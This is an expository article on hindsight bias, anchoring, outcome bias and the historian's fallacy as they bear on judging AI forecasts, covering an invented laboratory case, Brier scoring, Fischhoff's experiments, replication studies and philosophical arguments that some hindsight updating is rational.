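# Hindsight bias, anchoring, outcome bias and the historian's fallacy in judgements about AI progress and risk

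## Four errors in judging forecasts and decisions

Anchoring, hindsight bias, outcome bias and the historian's fallacy are four mistakes people make about uncertain events. Anchoring distorts an estimate while someone is making it. The other three occur afterwards, when someone looks back at a forecast or decision and knows more than anyone did at the time. Psychologists have studied anchoring, hindsight bias and outcome bias in experiments since the 1970s and 1980s. The American historian David Hackett Fischer named the historian's fallacy in 1970, as a fault in how historians explain the past.

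People have many chances to make all four errors when judging artificial intelligence. Forecasters put probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, laboratories plan around those probabilities, and a year or two later people argue over who saw the result coming and who should have. These arguments affect whose next forecast people trust and which safety decisions look foolish.

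### An invented case

Nothing in this case happened, and the numbers are there only to make the errors visible.

In January 2025 a laboratory wants to know how likely its next model is to score at least 80% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare AI systems) by the end of December. A model that strong would need tighter security. Building the security now costs $1 million. Waiting costs nothing if the model scores below 80%, but $2.5 million for a rushed job if it reaches 80%. The laboratory asks a forecaster, who gives 20% and writes the number in a dated file. At 20%, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × $2.5 million, or $500,000, which is half the cost of building now, so the laboratory waits. In June an outside group publishes a new training method. In December the model scores 83%.

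The forecaster had already made an error in January. She started from the best score of 2024 and moved upward until the figure felt high enough. Suppose that, with the same evidence, she would have forecast 15 points higher if she had started from the speed at which scores had been rising. That gap is due to anchoring, which is the influence of an earlier number or reference point on a later estimate beyond what its information warrants. Only the excess influence is an error, because last year's score is good evidence about this year's and a forecaster who ignored it would do worse.

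A month after the result, a colleague asks the forecaster what she had predicted. She sincerely answers about 60%, which is closer to the outcome than her actual forecast was. Hindsight bias is remembering one's forecast as closer to the outcome than it was, or judging the outcome to have been more predictable than it was, because one knows that it occurred. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, an early paper on the subject from 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people were largely unaware of how knowing the outcome had affected their judgement.

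Then a critic writes that the laboratory made a bad decision. He has read the file and doesn't dispute the 20% or the costs. His only argument is the 83%. This is outcome bias, which means rating a decision as better or worse because of its result when the result adds nothing about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to how good the decision was. But Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, point out that people naturally call ordering the fish a good decision when the fish turns out delicious. They are using "decision" to describe the whole episode, including the result, and that is not a mistake. The critic is mistaken only when he concludes from the 83% that the laboratory reasoned badly.

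Finally, a reviewer faults the forecaster's January analysis for leaving out the new training method, which came out in June. The reviewer has committed the historian's fallacy, which is reasoning as if people in the past had the information and perspective of those who now study them.

Ex ante evidence is the evidence available when a forecast or decision was made. Here it includes the 2024 scores, the papers published by January and the laboratory's own plans. Outcome knowledge is knowing how the event turned out when judging what was likely, or wise, beforehand. The June paper is neither, because it appeared too late to be ex ante evidence and a reader could know its contents without knowing what the model scored in December. Evidence of this kind is the reason for keeping the historian's fallacy separate from hindsight bias, though people often confuse the two.

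### What a false memory does to a score

How much does it matter that the forecaster remembers 60% instead of 20%? Weather forecasters supplied the usual way of putting a number on it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the distance between what a forecaster said and what happened. In the form most people now use, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

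$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. (Brier himself also added the squared error on the event's not happening, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every figure below.)

The recorded forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the remembered one scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, where lower is better. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The false memory therefore makes the forecast look clearly better than that baseline when it was far worse, so the forecaster has no reason to ask what went wrong in January, and the anchoring also goes unnoticed.

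Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed, and a line of algebra shows that he got it. If a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but states $q$, her expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

She cannot change the second term once she has formed her belief. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when she states exactly what she believes. This assumes that the score uses the number she stated in advance, and hindsight bias distorts people's memory of that number.

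A single score of 0.64 is still weak evidence against a forecaster. Events to which a good forecaster gives 20% should happen one time in five, and she will score 0.64 each time they do. Judging her properly requires a series of forecasts and a second measure, calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If she is well calibrated, events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated and still give no information specific to tomorrow. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 100%.

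Suppose the forecaster in the invented case answered ten such questions with 20% each, and two of the events happened. Her calibration on these questions is perfect, and her average score is 0.16. If she later remembers giving 60% to the two events that happened, her remembered average improves to 0.064. The false memory does more harm to her sense of calibration. She now recalls eight events at 20%, none of which happened, and two at 60%, both of which did. On that record she looks underconfident in both directions, and the sensible correction would be to move her future forecasts towards 0% and 100%, even though her actual forecasts were well calibrated.

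### How the errors combine and come apart

| Error | When it acts | What it distorts | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | While someone makes an estimate | A probability | Forecasters with the same evidence give different estimates after seeing different starting numbers |
| Hindsight bias | After the outcome | A memory of a forecast, or a judgement of how predictable the event was | The dated forecast, or estimates from people who do not know the outcome |
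| Outcome bias | After the outcome | A rating of a decision | The same decision, with the same odds, gets a different rating when the result differs |
| Historian's fallacy | Whenever someone with later information looks back | An account of what others knew | A dated list of what was available at the time |

The dated file would expose the forecaster's false memory but not her anchoring, because the number in it was already anchored when she wrote it down. We know the 35% only because the case is invented. Nobody can observe what a real forecaster would have said from another starting point, so the evidence on anchoring comes mostly from experiments that compare groups.

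Hindsight bias, outcome bias and the historian's fallacy tend to occur together because all three can arise when someone with new information reviews an old judgement. One error can also lead to another. The laboratory's choice breaks even at a probability of 40%, since 0.4 × $2.5 million is the $1 million it would have cost to build at once. Below 40%, waiting had the lower expected cost. This would also have been true at 35%, so the anchoring did not change what the laboratory should have done. Suppose hindsight bias leads the critic to believe that the chance in January was 60%. At that probability, waiting had an expected cost of $1.5 million and was a bad bet, so his verdict follows correctly from a false probability. If he arrived at 60% by imagining that everyone in January knew the June method, the false probability came from the historian's fallacy.

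Yet each error can occur alone. The forecaster can misremember her number without having any opinion about the laboratory. The critic as first described accepts the 20% and still condemns the decision, so he shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. The reviewer can make his error before the outcome is known. He could have faulted the January analysis in September, when he had the June paper but not the model's score.

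Baron and Hershey described two ways a result can affect how people rate a decision. It can change how probable they think the result was, which then changes the rating, or it can change the rating directly. They isolated the direct effect by telling their subjects the odds, and the result still affected the ratings. Blank and colleagues looked for both effects at once outside the laboratory. About two weeks after the 2012 Olympics, they began asking people in Britain and Germany to rate, on four-point scales, how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London was. Of the 367 volunteers, 282 gave usable answers.

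In both countries, people rated the decision about 0.6 points higher for each extra point they gave the success of the Games. For each extra point they gave the foreseeability of a good result, they rated the decision a further 0.15 points higher in Britain and 0.23 in Germany. The indirect effect, in which success makes the result look foreseeable and foreseeability then raises the rating of the decision, was 0.04 in Britain and 0.03 in Germany, neither distinguishable from zero. Blank and colleagues interpret these results as two separate effects, though they allow that one might work through the other in other circumstances.

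The study is weaker evidence than it may seem that outcome bias can occur on its own. The researchers could not assign people to a good or a bad Olympics, so enthusiasm for the Games could have raised several of the ratings together. They also had no forecasts from before the Games for comparison, so their foreseeability question measured people's impressions but not whether those impressions were biased. The experiment with fixed odds provides stronger evidence.

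### The route into debates on AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, helped bring this psychology into arguments about AI early on. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) reviewed experiments on calibration and on biases including hindsight bias and anchoring, for people who estimate the chance of catastrophe. The chapter appeared in an Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks, which also included his chapter on AI. He had already shared drafts of both, announcing them to mailing lists on AI and transhumanism in *Two draft papers*. The 2008 chapter has no section on outcome bias or the historian's fallacy, though one of its arguments comes close to describing the latter.

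That argument concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, an O-ring, had stiffened in the cold. There had been warning signs about the O-rings, but Yudkowsky argues that preventing the disaster without hindsight would have meant attending to every warning that looked equally serious, and that people who know the outcome forget how much that would have required. When he made the same point about the attacks of September 11 in a blog post, *Hindsight bias* (2007), a reader objected that groups do make mistakes which better planning would have caught, and that one should not excuse them merely because a bias could explain the criticism. Another reader said that officials responsible for preventing terrorism had been worried about something very like the attacks, and that their superiors had ignored them. Someone replied by asking which other fifty things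 those officials were worried about. That is a fair question with a factual answer. A dated list of the warnings, showing how seriously each was taken at the time, would help greatly in judging whether the superiors were negligent.

Yudkowsky worried that films could anchor people's judgements about AI. He reasoned that if a random number can shift an estimate, a whole film should shift it further, and he complained about how many news stories on AI cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He was extrapolating from experiments on other subjects, and said himself that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed.

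He also warned readers against using the list of biases to accuse opponents. He argued that anyone who thinks an opponent has made a psychological error should first show what the opponent got wrong about the world: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He applied some of this to himself, recalling that he had once put a 90% probability on somebody building artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By 2008, that statement looked to him like "complete gibberish".

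The window has now closed, but the forecast still cannot be scored. The chapter gives it from memory and without a date, and it lacks resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The event happened if "artificial intelligence" means programs that hold a conversation and write software, which gives a Brier score of 0.01, but not if it means machines that do every task better than people, which gives a score of 0.81.

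## Hindsight bias in experiments

Yudkowsky gave his old 90% estimate from memory. He may have remembered it correctly, but people recalling an old probability tend to move it towards what they now believe happened. Psychologists study hindsight bias with two standard designs. In the memory design, people make an estimate, learn the answer and then try to recall their estimate. In the hypothetical design, people who know an outcome say what they would have estimated without knowing it, and researchers compare their answers with those of people who did not know it.

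The forecaster in the invented case, who wrote 20% and remembered 60%, made the mistake that the memory design measures. A colleague who wrote down no forecast but feels sure he would have said 60% may be making the one that the hypothetical design measures.

### Judging a war after learning who won

The hypothetical design comes from Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with students at two Israeli universities. The students read a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It described a small force of brave Gurkhas fighting in mountains that suited their raids, and British officers who learned caution only after some sharp defeats. The passage stopped before the war ended. The students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

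In the first experiment, one group read only the passage, and four others read it with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened. The British won, so three of these four received false information. English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

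Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher average probability when they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

He also worked out how much the odds had changed. If $p_0$ is the average probability from students who read no ending and $p_1$ is the average from students who read that this ending happened, the change is

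$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

For the British victory this comes to about 2.6. The average over all 24 comparisons was 1.96, so reading that something had happened roughly doubled its odds. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. For example, an event at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and doubling them to 1 to 2 gives 33%. The odds rose most for the endings that had seemed least likely.

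This experiment alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the Gurkhas, and perhaps ought to raise the probability of that outcome. Fischhoff's second experiment avoided this problem. He gave 80 students the same stories, each with an ending, and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The right answer was therefore what students who had read no ending said. On average, the 80 students gave the reported ending a probability 9.2 points higher than that. Trying to ignore the ending barely helped, since the rise was 10.8 points among students who did not try, and the difference was not statistically significant.

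In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that ending than those who had not. Anyone who reviews another person's forecast after the event is in the same position as the students who had read an ending.

A weakness of the second experiment is that Fischhoff took his comparison figures from the groups in the first, so he had not assigned students at random to know or not know the outcome. But he did assign the four outcomes at random among the 80 students. All of them were trying to answer as if they had read no outcome, yet their answers differed according to the one they had read. In the case of a therapy patient called George, students who read that one outcome had happened gave it a 57% probability, while those who read one of the other three gave it between 32% and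 38%.

The results also varied widely between the four stories. Each student's probabilities for a story's four endings had to add up to 100%, so students who had not been told the ending gave the four an average of 25%. Students who had been told an ending and tried to ignore it gave it an average of 39% for George, 38% for the other patient, 33% for the riot and 26% for the war. The Gurkha war is a favourite illustration of hindsight bias, but it produced almost none in this experiment. Fischhoff saw no reason for the weak result except sampling error. He may have been right, since each group had only 15 to 20 students, but some stories may also produce less of the bias than others.

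### Remembering forecasts about Nixon

In 1972 President Nixon visited China in February and the Soviet Union in May. Fischhoff and Beyth used the two trips to test memory in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), a report that became a journal article in 1975. Before each trip, they asked Israeli students for the probability of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. They did not mention that there would be a second questionnaire.

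Some students received the second questionnaire two weeks after the first, and others three to six months after. It listed the same outcomes in a different order and asked students to recall the probabilities they had given or, if they could not remember one, to give the number they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which outcomes they thought had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth used these beliefs to score the answers, which was useful because the students often disagreed with one another and with the press about what had happened.

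About three-quarters of students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it. The first effect seems to have grown stronger with time. It appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

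How far did the remembered numbers move? Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. For events that students believed had happened, it was

$$r = 54 + 0.37f$$

where $f$ is the percentage a student first gave and $r$ is the percentage typically recalled. A forecast of 20% comes back as about 61%, almost exactly the false memory in the invented case. A forecast of 90% comes back as 87%, so confident forecasts of events that happened hardly changed.

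The figure of 61% is a rough estimate, because some points on the line rest on five answers or fewer. Ordinary forgetting also pulls remembered numbers towards the middle of the scale, but it would affect all events alike. For events that students believed had not happened, the line was $r = 7 + 0.63f$, so a forecast of 20% was remembered as about 20%. The difference between the two lines is the evidence for hindsight bias.

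These memories kept the students from seeing that they had been surprised. Of the events they had originally given a 0% chance, they believed that 10% had happened. Of the events they remembered rating below 30%, they believed that hardly any had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how this could affect someone who gives an event a 30% chance, is caught unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. He decides to prepare in future for anything he rates at 50%. But he will rate the next similar event at 30% again, so he will still be unprepared.

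Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before the trips what they would have predicted. About as many of them leaned towards the outcome as did students who had made forecasts. Making a forecast apparently did little to reduce the bias when people could no longer see the number they had given.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

People use "hindsight bias" for three things that can occur separately: misremembering a forecast, feeling that an event was bound to happen, and feeling that people could have seen it coming. The memory design measures misremembering. Fischhoff's first experiment comes closest to measuring felt inevitability, because participants judged how probable an ending was. His other two experiments come closer to measuring felt foreseeability, because participants estimated what someone who didn't know the ending would have thought.

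*Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974), a less technical account of the same research, explains the difference with the case of Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer who ran away in 1974 after the Oregon State Penitentiary let him out on an overnight pass. Someone could insist that Bowles was always going to run and still deny that anyone could have known it. People do sometimes hold both beliefs. *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise after the Event* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) cites research by Blank and Nestler in which people saw Leipzig's failed bid for the Olympics as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

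Similarly, someone may believe that capable language models were inevitable once computers became cheap enough, but not that a forecaster in 2015 should have been able to predict when they would arrive.

Blame usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. In *Looking Backward and Forward*, Bernstein and colleagues (2016) discuss an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had not warned the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. Bernstein and colleagues think hindsight bias probably affected the original verdict. That is plausible, but nobody can establish it from a single trial, since no other court judged the same evidence without knowing about the earthquake.

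### Why people do it

One explanation for hindsight bias is that people make sense of an outcome by reinterpreting the earlier facts. After Bowles, a model prisoner, escaped, a local newspaper said that his record, "as we read it now", showed he could not be trusted. If he had come back the next morning, the same record would have looked like proof that he had reformed.

Fischhoff's students did something similar with the Gurkha passage. He had them rate, from 1 to 7, how much each fact had mattered to the ending. Hebrew-speaking students who knew no ending gave the British officers' hard-won caution an average of 4.3. The average was 5.8 among those who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. In the second experiment, students tried to ignore the ending, but their ratings still followed it. If an outcome changes how important a dozen facts seem, a person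 who wants to recover his earlier view has to undo each change, and he never noticed making most of them. Fischhoff could not tell whether people feel that the event was inevitable and then look for signs of it, or fit the facts together first and get the feeling of inevitability from the result.

Another explanation applies especially to memory. Suppose someone guesses the height of the Eiffel Tower, learns that it is 300 metres and later has to recall her guess. If she has forgotten it, she has to work out what she would have said while knowing the right answer, and her reconstructed guess ends up closer to 300 than the original was. Blank, Musch and Pohl distinguish this biased reconstruction from a second possibility, in which learning the answer damages the memory of the original guess itself.

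If rebuilding with new knowledge causes the bias, people should show it after learning anything that changes their general idea of the subject, even if they don't learn the answer to the question they were asked. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues (2023) that found this. People estimated the populations of countries and then learned some true figures. Their memories of their estimates moved towards the truth even when the figures they had learned were for other countries. The bias also occurred together with better estimates for countries they had not yet judged.

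That makes hindsight bias look like a side effect of learning, so a forecaster's memory of an old AI forecast could shift as she learns about the field in general, before the forecast has come true or failed. But most people know very little about country populations, so a handful of true figures can teach them a lot. Kreis and colleagues thought the link with learning might depend on this, so they designed a further experiment with 300 people about the sugar in foods, where people already have some idea of the range.

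People may also have motives for misjudging the past. It is flattering to have known all along, but a person who faces blame for a bad result has reason to say that nobody could have foreseen it. Neither motive explains much about Fischhoff's second experiment, in which anonymous students judged events that had nothing to do with them. The Nixon study also fits poorly with vanity. Students who wanted to look wise would gain as much by remembering lower probabilities for events that did not happen as by remembering higher ones for events that did, yet their memories shifted clearly only for events they believed had happened. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined the results of 122 studies in *The hindsight bias*. They also found an asymmetry in the effect and took it as a sign that motives are probably not the main cause.

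The two designs may measure different processes. Higham and colleagues, in *Auditory Hindsight Bias*, worked with sounds whose content some listeners already knew. They suggest that when people recall an earlier judgement, what they know distorts how they reconstruct it. When people estimate what someone else would hear, they do not allow enough for how much clearer the recording sounds to them because they know its content. Blank, Musch and Pohl conclude that no single theory explains every form of the bias, probably because several processes produce it.

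### Results that look certain to repeat

Researchers often hear that their findings were obvious and the research unnecessary. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) consider this complaint in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. If learning a result makes it seem to have been predictable all along, the person complaining may be sincere and still have been unable to predict it.

Participants read short descriptions of scientific studies. Some learned the result of the first trial and then judged how likely further trials were to repeat it. Others, who did not know the result, considered each possible result and judged how likely it would be to repeat if it occurred. Both groups were judging how likely a given first result was to repeat, so knowing that it had actually occurred should not have made people more confident. But the participants who had learned the result were more confident that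 it would repeat.

Hindsight bias can therefore affect judgements about the future. Someone who reads that an experiment worked once may become too sure that it will work again. This is a problem in any field where striking results attract attention before anyone has repeated them.

Slovic and Fischhoff also asked people who knew the result to explain how the study could have come out the other way. This reduced the effect but did not remove it. The reduction supports the sense-making explanation, because people who have to explain the result that did not occur can no longer rely on a single story that leads to the one that did.

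### How large and how reliable the effect is

The early experiments had small groups, so their averages are a poor guide to the size of the effect. In their meta-analysis, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham put the overall correlation at r = .17, which they called small. The effect depended on how familiar people were with the task and the kind of outcome information they received, and general-knowledge questions like the Eiffel Tower one may give unusually large effects. They estimated that hindsight bias might change the decisions of as few as 0% of the population and at most 7% to 27%, depending on the circumstances. A later meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues (2004) also found a modest average effect.

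Later researchers usually report a different measure, $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. For groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.35. Of two recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, one found a larger effect than this and the other a smaller one.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) found clear hindsight bias in two replications. They repeated Fischhoff's experiment with 890 people and got an average $d$ of 0.60, and repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people and got 0.40.

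Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, did not find hindsight bias when they tested 431 people in Brazil. They saw no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave a $d$ of 0.12.

| Source | Evidence | $d$ | How often a person who knows the outcome gives it the higher probability |
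|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 earlier studies | about 0.35 | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | 890 people, Fischhoff's second experiment | 0.60 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues | 608 people, Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment | 0.40 | 61% |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 people, Fischhoff's second experiment | 0.12 | 53% |

The last column gives a probability for one person picked at random from each group, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. If there were no effect, the probability would be 50%.

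The Brazilian sample was smaller, but that is probably not enough to explain why the two attempts at the same experiment disagreed. Suppose Seda and colleagues divided their 431 people evenly into five groups, one for each ending and one with no ending. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, a comparison between two of these groups would detect an effect of 0.60 about 98% of the time and an effect of 0.35 about 62% of the time. So the Brazilian study could easily have missed an effect of the size found in the older literature, but it should have found one as large as Chen and colleagues reported.

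The pooled result is also hard to interpret. Seda and colleagues report an estimate of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. An interval for this kind of measure should be roughly centred on the estimate, but this one is centred on 0.22, so at least one of the three numbers may be a misprint. If the estimate and the upper bound are correct, the lower bound should be about −0.13, and the pooled result would be consistent with no effect.

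The stories may account for part of the disagreement. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the Gurkha war raised the average by about 1 point and the case of George by about 14, so a study's overall result could depend heavily on how it weights each story. Attention may also matter. The outcome was a single sentence at the end of a passage about strangers, and a participant who skims it has little knowledge of the outcome to ignore. Culture alone is a less convincing explanation, because Fischhoff found the effect in Hebrew-speaking students reading about a British colonial war. Nobody has yet separated these possibilities by running both versions side by side.

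FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists two failed replications of Fischhoff's experiments and one success in its replication atlas. The two failures, the Brazilian study and Pinto (2024), have similar titles and report their main results in nearly the same words, so they may share their data. It would therefore be wrong to count them as outnumbering the success. The Brazilian study is also still a preprint. For now the older average of about 0.35 seems a better guess than either new figure, though even that may be too high if studies that found the bias were easier to publish.

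The larger gap for forecasters is that both attempts used the hypothetical design, in which people do not recall a forecast they made. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether the students in the Nixon study misremembered their own forecasts.

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff still maintains that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real-world settings. He describes the error as people's failure to realise how much an event has changed the way they see the world. This leaves open how much the event should have changed their view.

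## Can it be rational to revise a past probability after the outcome?

After a surprising event, people sometimes ought to raise their estimate of how likely the earlier evidence made it. Psychologists measure the hindsight shift as the difference between the probability people give without knowing the outcome and the one they give or recall when they know it. The measurement alone doesn't show whether the shift is a mistake. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2019) argues that it often isn't. He uses "hindsight bias" for any rise in a person's estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported an event, whether or not the rise is justified. He accepts that people can shift too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

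### Two things a reviewer may not know

Hedden notes that a reviewer rarely has all the evidence that was available beforehand. In one experiment on juries, people judged how likely a train derailment had been, using expert testimony, an official declaration that the track was hazardous and the railroad's appeal against it. But a long-serving railroad employee would also have had years of observations that no briefing could convey. Hedden also assumes that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, since anyone who denies this has little reason to trust evidence about anything. So if the train did derail, the employees' unrecorded observations are more likely to have pointed to danger. A juror who learns of the derailment should therefore raise her estimate of how strongly the employees' evidence indicated that the train would derail.

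Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, had already made a similar argument about lawsuits. If a manufacturer were omniscient, an accident would prove that it had known the accident was coming. Real manufacturers are not omniscient, but they usually know more about their products than a jury does, so an accident is still some evidence about what they knew. Sanchirico limits the argument to cases where the manufacturer was in a position to know about the danger and is now unable or unwilling to tell the jury everything it knew.

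A reviewer can also have every document and still be unsure what the documents supported. Hedden imagines someone who has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to write one step of the statistical formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. She can't tell which is right, so she is 50% confident that a particular exposed person will get it. When that person does get it, she should become almost certain that her data had supported 99.9% all along.

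There is no formula for weighing most evidence, but the same uncertainty arises whenever people weigh one consideration against another. For example, someone may not know how much to favour a simple explanation over a complicated one that fits the data more closely. Learning which explanation was true gives her some evidence about how she should have weighed them.

The mathematics behind this is a symmetry in probability:

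$$P(A\mid B) > P(A) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(B\mid A) > P(B)$$

Here $A$ is the event and $B$ is the claim that the evidence strongly supported it. If learning $B$ would make a person more confident of $A$, then learning $A$ should make her more confident of $B$, because both conditions mean that $A$ and $B$ occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Hedden and Dorst (2021) illustrate this with a coin in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*. Learning that a coin is biased towards heads should make someone more confident that it will land heads, so seeing it land heads should make her more confident that it is biased towards heads.

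Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* examines the harder case, in which the reviewer knows exactly what the evidence was. A fan has read everything about whether a fictional basketball star will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami. He is fairly confident that the evidence favours Cleveland, but the player chooses Miami. Bronfman argues that the fan now has some evidence that he was wrong to expect Cleveland. The argument depends on treating ideal reasoning like an expert's opinion. Someone unsure of her own legal reasoning should be more confident that a ruling is lawful if she assumes that a good lawyer who has read the same documents thinks so. She should defer at least as much to what perfect reasoning about those documents would conclude.

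The fan could not have known what the player would decide, so it would be unfair to blame him for failing to use the outcome. But the outcome can be evidence that he gave too much weight to hometown loyalty, which he could have weighed differently at the time.

The second half of the argument might not apply to a perfect reasoner. If she always knew exactly what her evidence supported, she could learn nothing more about that from the outcome. Hedden doubts that even a perfect reasoner would be so certain, because she could not rule out having made a mistake. Either way, human reviewers do make mistakes in weighing evidence and should allow for them.

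### How far the probability should move

Suppose a reviewer doesn't yet know whether an event happened. She is evenly unsure whether the ex ante evidence supported a probability of 10% or 40%, so her average is 25%. Suppose also that she has no other information about the event, so that if the evidence supported 40%, she thinks the event had a 40% chance. Then she learns that it happened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new chance that 40% was the right reading:

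$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.8$$

Her new average is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%.

| | Before she knows | If the event happened | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the evidence supported 40% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that the evidence supported 10% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 25% | 34% | 22% |

Bayes' rule therefore requires a shift from 25% to 34%. A shift to 70% is an error, because she never thought the evidence might support more than 40%. To reach 70% rationally, she would have needed very different doubts at the start, such as a 36% chance that the evidence supported 70% and a 64% chance that it ruled the event out.

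The last column shows that the reviewer should lower her estimate to 22% if the event doesn't happen, just as she should raise it to 34% if it does. She gives the event a 25% chance, so the average of her revised estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 22% = 25%, the same as her original estimate. She therefore can't expect in advance that learning the outcome will raise her estimate. A reviewer who raises her estimates when events happen but never lowers them when they don't is not following Bayes' rule, even if each increase looks reasonable.

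The rise is also larger than the fall, 9 points compared with 3, as it always is when the average starts below 50%. Psychologists have found an asymmetry in the same direction in experiments, but that alone doesn't show that people are reasoning like this.

The rational rise has a simple general form. If $m$ is the reviewer's average before she knows the outcome and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the probabilities she thinks the evidence might have supported, then

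$$\text{rise} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

In the example this is 0.0225 / 0.25 = 0.09. The more uncertain she was about what the evidence supported, the further she should move her estimate. If she was certain, the variance is zero and she should not move it at all. In the cancer example the two readings were so far apart that the average should rise from 50% to 99.8%, so even a very large shift does not prove bias.

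### Forecasts that people are unsure about

*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (Dorst, 2024) extends the argument to a person's own earlier opinions. Dorst asks readers to guess how confident his brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. A reader who guesses 60% should raise that guess on learning that Dorst does like broccoli, because his brother quite possibly knew. Dorst thinks people should treat their own past opinions the same way. Someone who says there is a 75% chance that a politician is too old to campaign well may not be sure that 75% is what she really thinks. If she trusts her own judgement and the politician does prove too old, she has some evidence that she had expected it.

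Let $P$ be her earlier probability, which she is now unsure of, and let $1_e$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The change in her estimate of $P$ when she learns that the event happened is

$$E(P\mid e) - E(P) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P, 1_e)}{\Pr(e)}$$

The covariance on the right is positive if she thinks her earlier probability, whatever it was, tended to be higher when the event was going to happen. Dorst shows that she should shift upwards exactly when this holds. If she trusts her earlier probabilities completely, so that events she gave 40% have a 40% chance, the covariance equals the variance and the formula is the same as the reviewer's.

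Some readers objected that a past credence, the probability a person gave to something, is a fixed fact. If a forecaster said 20% in January, nothing that happens in December can change that to 30%. They added that a forecaster who reports the higher number will overrate her own accuracy. One reader compared this to an exam, where seeing the answers afterwards doesn't entitle anyone to say she knew them when she sat it.

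The probability a forecaster stated is fixed, and a score must use it, but new evidence can improve an estimate of a fixed fact. Learning a man's shoe size may change a guess at his height, though not the height itself. Similarly, a forecaster who has forgotten her number has to estimate it, and the outcome is relevant if her forecasts are any good. Dorst's argument is less convincing when she remembers saying 20% and only wonders whether that expressed her real opinion.

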